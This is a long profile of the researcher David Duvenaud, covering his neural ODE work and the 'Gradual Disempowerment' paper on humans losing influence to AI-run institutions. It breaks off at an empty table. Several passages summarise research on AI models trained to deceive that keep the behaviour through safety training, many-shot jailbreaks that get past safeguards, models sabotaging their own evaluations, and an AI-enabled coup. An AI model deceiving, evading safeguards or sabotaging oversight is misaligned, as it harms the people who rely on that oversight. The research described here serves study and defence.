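# David Duvenaud on gradual disempowerment and the human future after AGI

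## His machine learning research and move into AI safety, to 2024

David Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, where he is an associate professor in both computer science and statistics. He became known for his machine learning research, especially the neural ordinary differential equation, a way of building neural networks. The paper that introduced it won a best paper award in 2018. From June 2023 to October 2024 he led a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He now works mostly on what will happen to people and their institutions once machines can do people's work.

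His views on that subject reached a wide audience through "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper he wrote with five colleagues on how people could lose influence over their societies without any AI seizing power. When he discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that some readers thought the paper had identified a neglected problem, some thought its scenarios very unlikely, and others thought them likely but did not mind them.

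Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the work a human can do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators or users intend. Duvenaud is unusual in asking what happens if alignment succeeds, since most warnings about AGI concern what happens if it fails. He took up that question after more than a decade of technical work on other topics.

### From automated statistics to molecules

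According to the CV on his university page, Duvenaud finished a computer science degree at the University of Manitoba in 2006 and co-founded Invenia, a consulting company whose projects led several major utilities to deploy automated energy forecasts. He then completed a master's degree at the University of British Columbia under Kevin Murphy and, from 2010 to 2014, a doctorate at Cambridge under Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani.

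At Cambridge he studied how much of a statistician's job a program could do. He used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process gives every possible curve some plausibility before any data arrive, and the data then shift that plausibility towards the curves that fit. The initial plausibilities depend on a formula called the kernel, which sets how similar a curve's values at two points should be. Some kernels favour smooth curves, for example, and others favour curves that repeat. A person normally chooses the kernel by judgement.

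In 2013 Duvenaud, James Lloyd, Roger Grosse, Joshua Tenenbaum and Ghahramani used a search to automate the choice of kernel. Duvenaud introduces the paper on his home page, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, with the question "How could an AI do statistics?" The five wrote a small grammar that combines simple kernels into a great many composite ones, such as a rising trend plus a yearly cycle. Each component has a plain meaning, so the kernel the search selects also serves as a description of the data. A year later the same group, with Lloyd as first author, had a program write that description as a report in English. The program was a prototype for a project they called the Automatic Statistician.

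From 2014 to 2016 Duvenaud was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with Ryan Adams, where his research moved from choosing models to tuning them. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training starts, usually by trial and error, such as how large a step the training procedure takes each time it corrects the network. In 2015 Dougal Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams showed that one can instead treat the whole training run as a single calculation and differentiate through it. This gives an exact gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a small change in each hyperparameter would alter the error on held-out data. They used this method to tune thousands of hyperparameters at once.

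Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Matthew Johnson wrote Autograd to compute the many derivatives this kind of work requires. It takes an ordinary Python program, including loops and branches, and computes the derivative of its output by applying the chain rule backwards from the last operation to the first. This method is called reverse-mode differentiation, or backpropagation when used in neural networks.

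Duvenaud also worked with the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik. In 2015 they and their co-authors built a neural network that operates directly on a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, in place of the hand-designed "fingerprints" chemists had used. A later paper, with Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli as first author, addressed the problem that molecules are discrete, so one can't be changed gradually into another. The researchers trained one network to turn a molecule into a point in a continuous space and a second to turn points back into molecules. A computer can then search the space by following gradients and convert the points it finds into new compounds.

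Much of this work reflects Duvenaud's preference for generative models, which learn how the data as a whole arise, whereas classifiers only sort inputs into categories. According to Universities Canada's *David Duvenaud*, a notice of his 2022 Sloan Fellowship, he prefers generative models because they can in principle answer any question about their domain. For example, a medical classifier gives the probability of one disease, while a generative model of patients could also give the probability of several diseases together.

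### The neural ordinary differential equation

Duvenaud joined the Toronto faculty in July 2016 and co-founded the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the city, the next year. His most cited idea came from work there with three students, Ricky Chen, Yulia Rubanova and Jesse Bettencourt, who share first authorship.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a residual network, a common design, each layer computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

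h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), θ(t))

Here h(t) is the list of numbers leaving layer t, f is the layer's calculation, and θ(t) stands for the layer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, began from a resemblance that others had already noticed. The formula has the form of Euler's method, perhaps the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer: find the current rate of change, move a short way in that direction, repeat. If one adds more and more layers and lets each make a smaller change, the staircase becomes a smooth curve, and a differential equation describes it:

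dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ)

A single network f now gives the rate of change at every moment, with the time t as one of its inputs. The model's input is h(0), and its output is h(T), the curve's position at a chosen end time T. Usually no formula gives h(T), so a numerical solver finds it. Mathematicians have been improving such solvers for more than 120 years. A modern solver estimates its own error and adjusts its steps to reach the accuracy the user requires, taking small steps where the curve bends sharply and long ones elsewhere. The designer no longer fixes the number of layers. The nearest equivalent is the number of times the solver evaluates f, which varies by input.

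Training such a model is harder than running it. It requires the gradient with respect to θ of the loss L, a number measuring how wrong the output is. Ordinary backpropagation would work back through every operation the solver performed, so the computer would have to store the intermediate results of every step, which fills up the memory when there are hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues got round this with the adjoint sensitivity method, which comes from the control theory of Lev Pontryagin and his co-workers in the early 1960s. (Yann LeCun and others had proposed it for continuous-time networks in 1988, without a practical demonstration.) The adjoint, a(t) = ∂L/∂h(t), measures how much the final loss would change if one nudged the state at time t. At the end time it follows directly from the loss. At earlier times it obeys a differential equation of its own:

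da/dt = −a(t)ᵀ ∂f/∂h

A solver can run this equation backwards from T to 0. The calculation needs h(t) along the way, but nobody has to have stored it: the solver recovers it by running the original equation backwards at the same time, starting from h(T). The gradient then comes from adding up contributions over the whole interval:

dL/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ a(t)ᵀ (∂f/∂θ) dt

At each moment, the parameters affect the rate of change by ∂f/∂θ, and a(t) converts that into an effect on the loss. In a simple case that can be checked by hand, h is a single number, f = θh, and the loss is h(T). The solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(θt), and the adjoint is a(t) = e^(θ(T−t)). Since ∂f/∂θ is h(t), the product inside the integral is h(0)e^(θT) at every moment, and the integral is T·h(0)e^(θT). Differentiating h(T) directly with respect to θ gives the same result.

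The method saves memory because its memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. It needs extra calculation on the backward pass, since the solver must reconstruct the path it did not store. Two smaller drawbacks are that the user has to choose error tolerances for both directions and that the reconstructed path can drift from the original. Storing a few checkpoints can correct the drift, though Chen and colleagues reported that it caused them no practical problems.

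*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) measures the trade-off between memory and speed on simulated networks of objects joined by springs. The adjoint method was slower than direct backpropagation in every case where both finished. With 100 objects at the shortest observation interval, the adjoint method used about 1.9 gigabytes of memory and 5.4 seconds per pass through the data, while direct backpropagation used about 16 gigabytes and 3.5 seconds. At an interval ten times as long, direct backpropagation ran out of memory, while the adjoint method still needed less than two gigabytes.

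The original paper tested ordinary classification on handwritten digits, where the new model misclassified 0.42% of images and a residual network 0.41%. Since the new model was no more accurate, the case for it had to rest on what continuous time makes possible, such as handling data that arrive at irregular moments, as medical records do. Chen and colleagues gave their model 30 of the 100 points on each of a set of noisy spirals and had it continue the curves. Its typical error was 0.16, against 0.39 for a standard recurrent network.

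Another is the normalizing flow, a generative model that transforms simple random noise into something resembling the data while tracking how probable each result is. With discrete layers, tracking the probability requires a determinant, and the computation needed generally grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues proved that in continuous time it requires only a trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

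### Duvenaud against his own paper

The paper was one of four to win a best paper award at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in December 2018. A year later, at a NeurIPS workshop for researchers looking back on their own work, Duvenaud (2019) criticised it in *Reflecting on Neural ODEs*. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Noted ML Researcher Exposes His Own Paper At NeurIPS, Sets Healthy Precedent* (2019), he told the audience that the main motive had been to impress his Autograd co-authors. He said that the team had not tuned the baselines, the rival methods used for comparison, and had left claims unsupported. When people first raised doubts, he had become defensive and treated their objections as technicalities. He also thought the name had inflated the paper's reception. The working title had been "Training Infinitesimally Layered Neural Networks By Back Propagating Through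 Blackbox ODE Solvers".

An untuned recurrent network is a weak baseline, which may partly explain the gap in the spiral results above.

In early slides titled *Replacing Neural Networks with Black-Box ODE Solvers*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues made an unsupported claim by listing "Fewer parameters" among their model's advantages. On the digits, the model used 0.22 million parameters and the residual network used 0.60 million. But they compared it with a residual network of only one size, and a smaller one might have done equally well. In the current version of the paper, they thank Yuval Frommer for pointing out an unsupported claim about parameter efficiency.

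A second correction was not made until 2026. Earlier versions had reported, as a surprise, that the backward pass needed only about half as many evaluations of f as the forward pass. Leonardo Vanni and five colleagues traced the figure to a bug in the experiment's logging. The corrected ratio is about 0.8, and Chen and colleagues now suggest only that the adjoint method can take slightly less computation in that setting. This does not hold for the spring networks, where the backward pass took at least as many evaluations as the forward pass in every run, and three times as many in one run.

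Neural ODEs also have a limit that tuning cannot remove. Dupont, Doucet and Teh proved in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that the method cannot represent some functions, and Duvenaud included their objection in his talk. The simplest example is f(x) = −x on a line. The model would have to carry 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, so the two paths would have to meet. But a differential equation of this kind allows only one path through any point at a given time. Dupont and colleagues give the model extra dimensions, in which the paths can go around each other.

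In April 2020 the TWIML AI Podcast was still advertising its episode *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with David Duvenaud* (2020) as a conversation about whether such equations might replace "the backbone" of neural networks. They did not, and large language models are still stacks of discrete layers. The method has lasted in applications where time is continuous. *ICODEN* (2026), for instance, applies it to studies in which researchers know only that an event, such as the onset of a disease, happened between two examinations.

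### The students and the papers that followed

Much of the follow-up came from students. Rubanova led a fuller treatment of irregular time series. Chen led work on residual flows, another kind of generative model. Bettencourt and Jacob Kelly found ways to keep the equations easy to solve, since they tend to need more computation as training goes on. Will Grathwohl was first author of FFJORD, which replaced the exact trace with a random estimate that took less computation, making continuous flows practical for larger problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was a co-author of that paper.

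Grathwohl also led "Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model" (2020), which applied Duvenaud's long-standing preference for generative models to classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each category, and these scores are usually turned into probabilities that add up to one for each image. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they carry no information about the overall level of the scores. Grathwohl and his co-authors used that level to measure how plausible the image itself is, and trained the network on this measure and the category probabilities together. The combined model could generate images as well as label them. Its confidence estimates were also more accurate, and it was better at detecting inputs unlike its training data and at resisting inputs designed to fool it. But training was slow and unstable, and Grathwohl and Kelly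 led a follow-up in 2021 to address that.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that several of his former students have since gone to Anthropic, xAI and Google. Grosse, his co-author from the kernel search, became his colleague at Toronto and then also at Anthropic. The programme committee list for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* in December 2025 gave both affiliations for Grosse.

### Why he turned to safety

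Duvenaud's CV suggests that he was interested in AI safety well before he moved into the field. He spoke at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to human survival, in 2014 and 2015, and he helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI in 2017. In the spring of 2023 he gave interviews to the BBC and the CBC about the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That year he, Dami Choi and Yonadav Shavit also published a protocol, which they compared to nuclear inspection, that would let a company prove to an outside inspector what data it had trained a model on.

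Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his concern began partly with a question he put to people at different AI companies. He asked how an aligned AGI, once a company had built it, would come to be running the country or the world. He expected the government to ask for "the version of the AI that never refuses" an order, and the company to have to hand it over one way or another. Better alignment research does not settle who will control the AGI, because alignment makes a system serve whoever operates it.

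In a comment on the forum LessWrong, written after the 2025 paper came out, Duvenaud said he had spent two years asking people at the major labs, including founders, for any details of a good future after AGI. He said most had clearly not thought about it much, and he had not heard of any plan beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The closest thing he found was a checklist by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, which he thought barely covered power, the state and what people would do. This is his own account of private conversations, and a company might have plans it doesn't share. But he was in an unusually good position to ask, since he was probably working at one of the labs for much of that time.

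These are recollections, and they explain his interest in life after AGI better than they explain why he joined Anthropic. He says tenure made the change possible. He thinks it exists so that professors can take up directions most of their colleagues disagree with, as many of his did. He said that academics who believed AGI might be close had mostly left for the companies, and he thought those who remained in machine learning were too dismissive. He admits he has no particular expertise in the new subject.

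### Anthropic, 2023 to 2024

Duvenaud spent his sabbatical at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, leading a team of five as Team Lead, Alignment Evaluations. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to match its precautions to what its models could do, which requires tests that measure those abilities correctly. The team studied whether a model could undermine the company's efforts to test it, monitor it or decide whether to release it.

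He co-wrote three 2024 papers that still come up in discussions of his work. "Sleeper Agents" showed that when researchers deliberately trained a model to behave deceptively, the behaviour could survive later safety training. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" showed that users could get around models' safeguards in a new way by using the longer inputs that models had begun to accept. "Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models" concluded that modest precautions were enough to guard against sabotage by that year's models, but that stronger precautions would probably be necessary soon.

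All three papers are now dated, since they concern models that the companies have replaced several times. Duvenaud was one of many authors on "Sleeper Agents" and leaves it out of the publication list in his CV. He is the last author on the other two, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the project. Cem Anil was first author on "Many-shot Jailbreaking", and Joe Benton was first author on the sabotage paper. The sabotage paper was the closest of the three to the assignment of Duvenaud's own team, and Duvenaud wrote some of its text.

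When readers on LessWrong asked what a crisis over sabotage would look like, he described a company that can be sure its model is safe only by adding expensive precautions, and knows that its competitors will release something similar regardless. He argued that good tests help by identifying the cheapest adequate precautions, but don't remove the competitive pressure.

He also came to think that company safety policies cover only part of the danger. He told 80,000 Hours that they address acute catastrophes, and that no single company can deal with slower changes that spread through a whole society, though companies could at least help measure them. In 2024 he became co-chair of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the University of Toronto's centre for the study of technology and society. "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared three months after he left Anthropic.

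## The January 2025 paper: losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of human influence to many separate decisions. Companies, governments and ordinary users each hand work to AI for reasons that seem sensible at the time, and eventually people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, share first authorship. Their co-authors are Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, David Krueger of Mila and the University of Montreal, and Duvenaud, who is listed last. Kulveit is also the corresponding author, and the paper is not mainly Duvenaud's work. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Kulveit had pushed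 for the part on culture and developed it.

### The premises

Condensed and slightly reordered, the argument runs as follows.

1. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people control them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work, thought and cooperation.
2. AI will become able to supply that work and thought, so institutions will stop needing people.
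3. Competition punishes any company, party or country that keeps people in roles machines can fill better.
4. Once institutions stop needing people, the open controls weaken too. A strike has no force if the strikers have no jobs, for example, and a boycott has little if the boycotters have no money.
5. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and capable AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

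Conclusion: institutions drift away from what people want, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

The second half of premise 1 is the paper's main idea. Apart from any vote or law, institutions are implicitly aligned with people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it. Even regimes that seized property and committed genocide still depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs, whereas a bad system without that dependence could last.

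The paper applies "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. An AI might do exactly what a company wants while the company does little that the public wants. Duvenaud therefore rejects the idea that the paper describes a contest between humans and machines. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that technical work on alignment is necessary but won't be enough.

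Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Elections and courts still exist when people lose their jobs. If elections and courts alone can hold a government to account, institutions could stop needing people without turning against them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a democracy's dependence on its citizens matters more than its elections. That is a historical judgement, and most of the evidence for it concerns the state.

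*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's similar one, points out that such accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a depression or a public revolt against automation could keep premise 2 from coming true, and a slow process leaves more time for one of these to happen.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to describe an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, even if none of them cares about the buyer. The buyer can afford it because somebody else wants their work.

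A sceptic could object that the same 60% held steady through electrification and the computer. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both kinds of task, people have no obvious work to move into, and those who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as consumers.

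This can happen without any employer wanting it. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and following safety rules, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. The process can also start early. If students and firms expect machines to do a job soon, they stop investing in training for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

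Many economists would object that this is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. Their better argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports in an hour or tutor 20 pupils, and a person can write one report or tutor one pupil. The machine gives up five reports for each pupil it tutors, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to tutor, even though the person is worse at both jobs.

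Duvenaud accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that people will in principle always be employable at some wage. But that wage could be very low. In the example, the person's hour of tutoring saves three minutes of machine time, so if machine time costs $20 an hour, nobody will pay more than $1 for the person's hour, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper.

Duvenaud's main reply is that the principle leaves out transaction costs and unreliability. Hiring somebody means finding, instructing and waiting for them, and correcting their mistakes. If that costs more than $1 an hour in the example, no wage makes the hire worthwhile. He compares future workers to 12-year-olds, whom employers wouldn't want even at a dollar an hour. The comparison is imperfect, because laws against child labour exist mainly to protect children. The argument is more convincing for surgery, where he expects putting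 a human in charge will come to seem irresponsible.

The reply is logically sound, but its strength depends on the size of these costs, which Duvenaud does not estimate. It is also weak for work that customers specifically want a person to do, such as live performance. The paper's argument would survive even if the economists were right on this point, because people's influence depends on their share of the economy. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something to sell, so everyone could have a job while labour's share of GDP fell close to zero.

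Early signs might also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. A period of rising pay would therefore be consistent with both this theory and competing theories.

The authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through state payments or owning AI, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Whether owning AI would protect people became the main dispute of 2025. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to last for some time, perhaps pleasantly, before any scarcity sets in.

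### The state

Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance drove states to become more inclusive and responsive. Collecting taxes depends mostly on voluntary compliance, and a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. AI reduces this reliance if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages and machines replace officials and police.

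Duvenaud states the claim more strongly. He thinks ordinary people have never had much control over their governments, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. He says he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government that needed people, and would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need them.

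He borrows a story from the political scientist Allan Dafoe about how the need arose. In this account, Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because mass armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, and such armies needed educated men. (Knights had left the battlefield well before the 1700s.) The elites disliked the change, but competition forced it on them. Duvenaud reasons that if military competition could give people power, it could also take that power away.

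His modern examples are weaker. He thinks Canada's governments ended Covid lockdowns earlier than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people out working, but impatient voters would explain that equally well. He also points to the truckers who blocked the Canadian capital to protest against a vaccine rule, which people couldn't do in an automated economy because they wouldn't have trucks.

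Wiblin doubted that a democracy would cancel elections just because its citizens had become unnecessary. Duvenaud agreed that the change would be gradual, and suggested how it might happen without a would-be dictator. Many people would have no job, plenty of free time and an income that depended on the state, so they could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment. Governments can tolerate protest when most people have to be at work in the morning, but without that limit it might become unmanageable, and any party in office would feel pressure to restrict it. Wiblin still wasn't sure that international competition would be fierce enough to make leaders do this against the wishes of a population with money and votes.

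The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where much of a favoured class holds comfortable make-work jobs and has very little room to disagree with the ruler, with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the wealth. These two cases support only a modest version of the theory. Oil money doesn't force a government to neglect its people, and Norway suggests that it makes a large difference to have strong institutions before the money arrives. But both countries still need people to do most kinds of work, so neither shows what happens when a state no longer needs people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment* named rentier states as one of the few concrete cases in the essay and asked for more.

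Research on competition between states bears more directly on premise 3. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly* by Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, and co-authors. MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe on the same theme at a July 2025 workshop that Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded the steps of the talk:

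- The form of a society's institutions affects how well its members live.
- It also affects how well the society competes.
- So competition selects among institutions over time.
- Under sufficiently competitive conditions, a technology that seems harmless can therefore make people worse off, by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

Schaeffer, who attended, couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The first two steps are close to platitudes. The substantive parts are the condition that competition is strong enough and the assumption that a given technology favours harsher institutions. By Dafoe's own account, the musket favoured kinder ones. AI would have to favour harsher ones, and premise 2 is the reason to think it would.

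*Technological change and the international system* offers independent evidence that rivalry shapes what governments do. The study, which covers two hundred years of technology adoption, found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, because leaders feared attack or coercion. It doesn't show that rivalry makes governments treat their citizens worse, since a government can adopt technology quickly and still treat them well.

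Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, submitted a reply to MacInnes's work, and the organisers scheduled it straight after MacInnes's talk. Patell used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better become more common, to look for equilibria, where no state gains by changing its strategy alone. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argued that some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. In *Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes*, one of the organisers describes the talk as a direct rebuttal.

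Patell's model is a counterexample to the claim that competition must erode welfare. Such an equilibrium can hold if each rival matches the other's cuts, though it may hold for a different reason in Patell's model. If one state moves money from pensions to weapons and the other immediately does the same, neither gains, so both may prefer to leave pensions alone. With many rivals, it is harder to watch and answer everyone. This fits the historical finding about concentrated power, since pressure to adopt technology was weaker when fewer states held the power.

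But the existence of a good equilibrium doesn't mean that states will reach it, and the result may not hold for three or more states. The result would matter a good deal if the United States and China were the only serious competitors after AGI, but less if companies and smaller states could also compete. The exchange pleased Duvenaud because MacInnes had made a claim clear enough to contradict.

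Dependence is only part of what can go wrong with a state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could make governments too strong, through surveillance and control, or too weak, as private actors with AGI undermine their legitimacy. A government that is too weak might want to protect its people but be unable to.

### Culture

Kulveit's part of the argument treats culture as something that evolves. Ideas, customs and beliefs compete for followers, and the ones that spread best become common whether or not they do anyone good. Until now they have all needed human hosts. Many spread because they helped the people who held them, such as recipes, money or ways of settling disputes. Harmful ones spread too, but there was a limit to the harm, since a community with sufficiently ruinous beliefs lost out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example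 is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. (A crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them, so defeat by outsiders had more to do with it than celibacy.)

Duvenaud thinks wealth and a single global culture have already weakened this limit, an argument he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. AI could weaken it further by making culture that needs no human hosts. Machines would write, recommend and pass on ideas, increasingly to one another, and the ideas that machines handle easily would spread most. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some of those models, including some from other companies,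 then adopted a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

Speed is a separate danger. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new forms of both faster than people learn to resist them. Here too, nobody has to intend the result. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but producers keep making it because better videos get fewer views. Giving every producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change that incentive.

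Tom Davidson, a researcher who also writes about AI-assisted coups, agreed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. But he also objected, as 80,000 Hours put it to Duvenaud, that people who still have most of the money would remain the paying audience, so even if AI wrote all the books, it would write them for human readers.

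Duvenaud replied that this market would survive as a niche beside a much larger and faster machine economy with its own culture. He fears that so much power nearby could crush the niche in many ways. His reply concedes a fair amount, since people may go on getting culture they like as long as they keep their property and institutions. The cultural danger would then depend heavily on the economic and political ones. A better answer to Davidson is in a footnote to the paper, which says that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If an audience's tastes came from AI systems, it could pay for all of its culture and still have very little influence over it.

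When 80,000 Hours asked Duvenaud in August 2025 for an early sign of cultural disempowerment, he chose GPT-4o. OpenAI had tried to retire that model when it released GPT-5 earlier in the month, but many users had formed intense attachments to it and protested until the company kept it available. Duvenaud found it striking that, without anyone planning it, people had come to value a particular AI and then caused a company to spend resources on running it.

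Wiblin didn't see how that counted as disempowerment, and Duvenaud conceded that in itself it didn't, because people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. The episode may even support Davidson's view, since paying customers overruled one of the most powerful AI companies. But it does make Duvenaud's prediction that many people will voluntarily campaign for AI systems more believable.

### How one loss speeds another

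Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures will spread between the areas, making it harder to use one area to correct trouble in another. For example, voters could protect jobs by law, or customers could insist on human work.

Suppose a country's accounting firms replace most of their staff with AI. Income tax receipts fall, company profits rise, and the government comes to rely on taxing those profits. A minister then proposes that a human must sign off every audit. The proposal threatens the government's main source of revenue, and the firms point out that a neighbouring country has no such rule. They also spend some of their profits persuading the public that the rule is backward. By now the public gets much of its news and advice from AI systems with the same commercial backers as the firms. Support for the rule fades and parliament drops it. The next industry automates faster, and fewer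 employed people are left to object.

Each person in this story acts sensibly, and none of them wants to disempower anybody. But the same links between the economy, the state and culture could carry influence the other way. The former accountants can still vote, and a government could tax AI profits heavily and pay them the money, which would keep them important as customers and donors. The links make a trend faster and harder to reverse, but they don't determine its direction. The argument relies for that on premise 3, that competition favours those who do without people. Duvenaud admits that AI will also help people see what is happening and coordinate against it, and that it isn't clear which effect would prevail in the long run.

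Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of influence that leaves people with little hold on the state, followed by a coup or some other quick seizure of power. The hard part of a coup today is persuading soldiers and their commanders to go along with it, but if the army were automated, the plotters would need only the access codes. He and his co-authors left such a seizure out of the paper to show that ordinary competition could produce much the same result without one.

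## The 2025 debate over ownership, AI advice and human control

Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed early criticism of the paper. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he labelled very rough notes, he treated the paper as a useful way of looking at two familiar dangers, AI systems seeking power and small groups of people gaining nearly all of it. He found it coherent that everybody might lose power even if the AIs were aligned, but thought this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit and Duvenaud both replied on LessWrong. Duvenaud also discussed life after AGI in podcast interviews with AXRP in March 2025, 80,000 Hours in August and the Future of Life Institute in December.

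Some of the disagreement came from different meanings of "alignment". Kulveit said the paper's argument holds if an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, but granted that the argument fails if an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson said that even with the first, weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

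### Owning the machines

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that humans will own the machines by default. If AIs aren't paid, everything they produce is income for the owners. If they are paid, he expects their wages to fall to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more chips and so more AIs. The AIs would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more than their running costs, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to know how to invest, since AIs could do it for them.

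Duvenaud's answer to 80,000 Hours was an analogy with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they had little part in the enormous new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. (Many of them did well out of coal and city land, and farm rents fell heavily only from the late 1870s.)

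The analogy with the aristocrats is a fair warning to anyone whose wealth is in a house or a savings account. It is less useful against Davidson, who assumes that people own the new source of wealth. The aristocrats also lost ground to other people, the factory owners. The equivalent after AGI would be a few very rich humans and a great many poor ones, which Davidson already expects.

Kulveit used the British monarchy to illustrate the difference between owning something and controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. A LessWrong reader objected that kings did not lose power gradually. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings yielded with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like an AI takeover in a few countries, followed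 by surrender in the rest.

Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they do now, when the economy already depends on them completely. Duvenaud's reply was his better argument. He said that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is right, and it applies even if the law stays as it is. People would be more vulnerable to a loss, but that is no reason to expect one. Davidson suggested that the state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. That would remove the yearly fight over payments, but a later government could still change the law.

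Duvenaud pointed to shares in AI companies as an example of people missing out without anyone intending it. In August 2025, an ordinary person who was sure AI would be the next big thing couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI because both were private, and better advice would not have helped. The economist Phil Trammell similarly argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that the shift of returns into private companies is already concentrating wealth.

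A reader on LessWrong pointed out that rules keeping most people out of private companies keep AIs out at least as firmly, so they can't explain why AIs would gain relative to people. Duvenaud answered that the few AIs inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly to exploit their position. The reader then asked why people with the same access, and with AI help, couldn't expand just as fast, and Duvenaud did not answer.

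One possible answer is that people have to live on their returns. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast. People start with an income of 90 that grows 3% a year, machines control an income of 10 that grows 20% a year, and the price of land rises in line with total income.

| Year | Human income | Machine-controlled income | Human share of total | Land that human income can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
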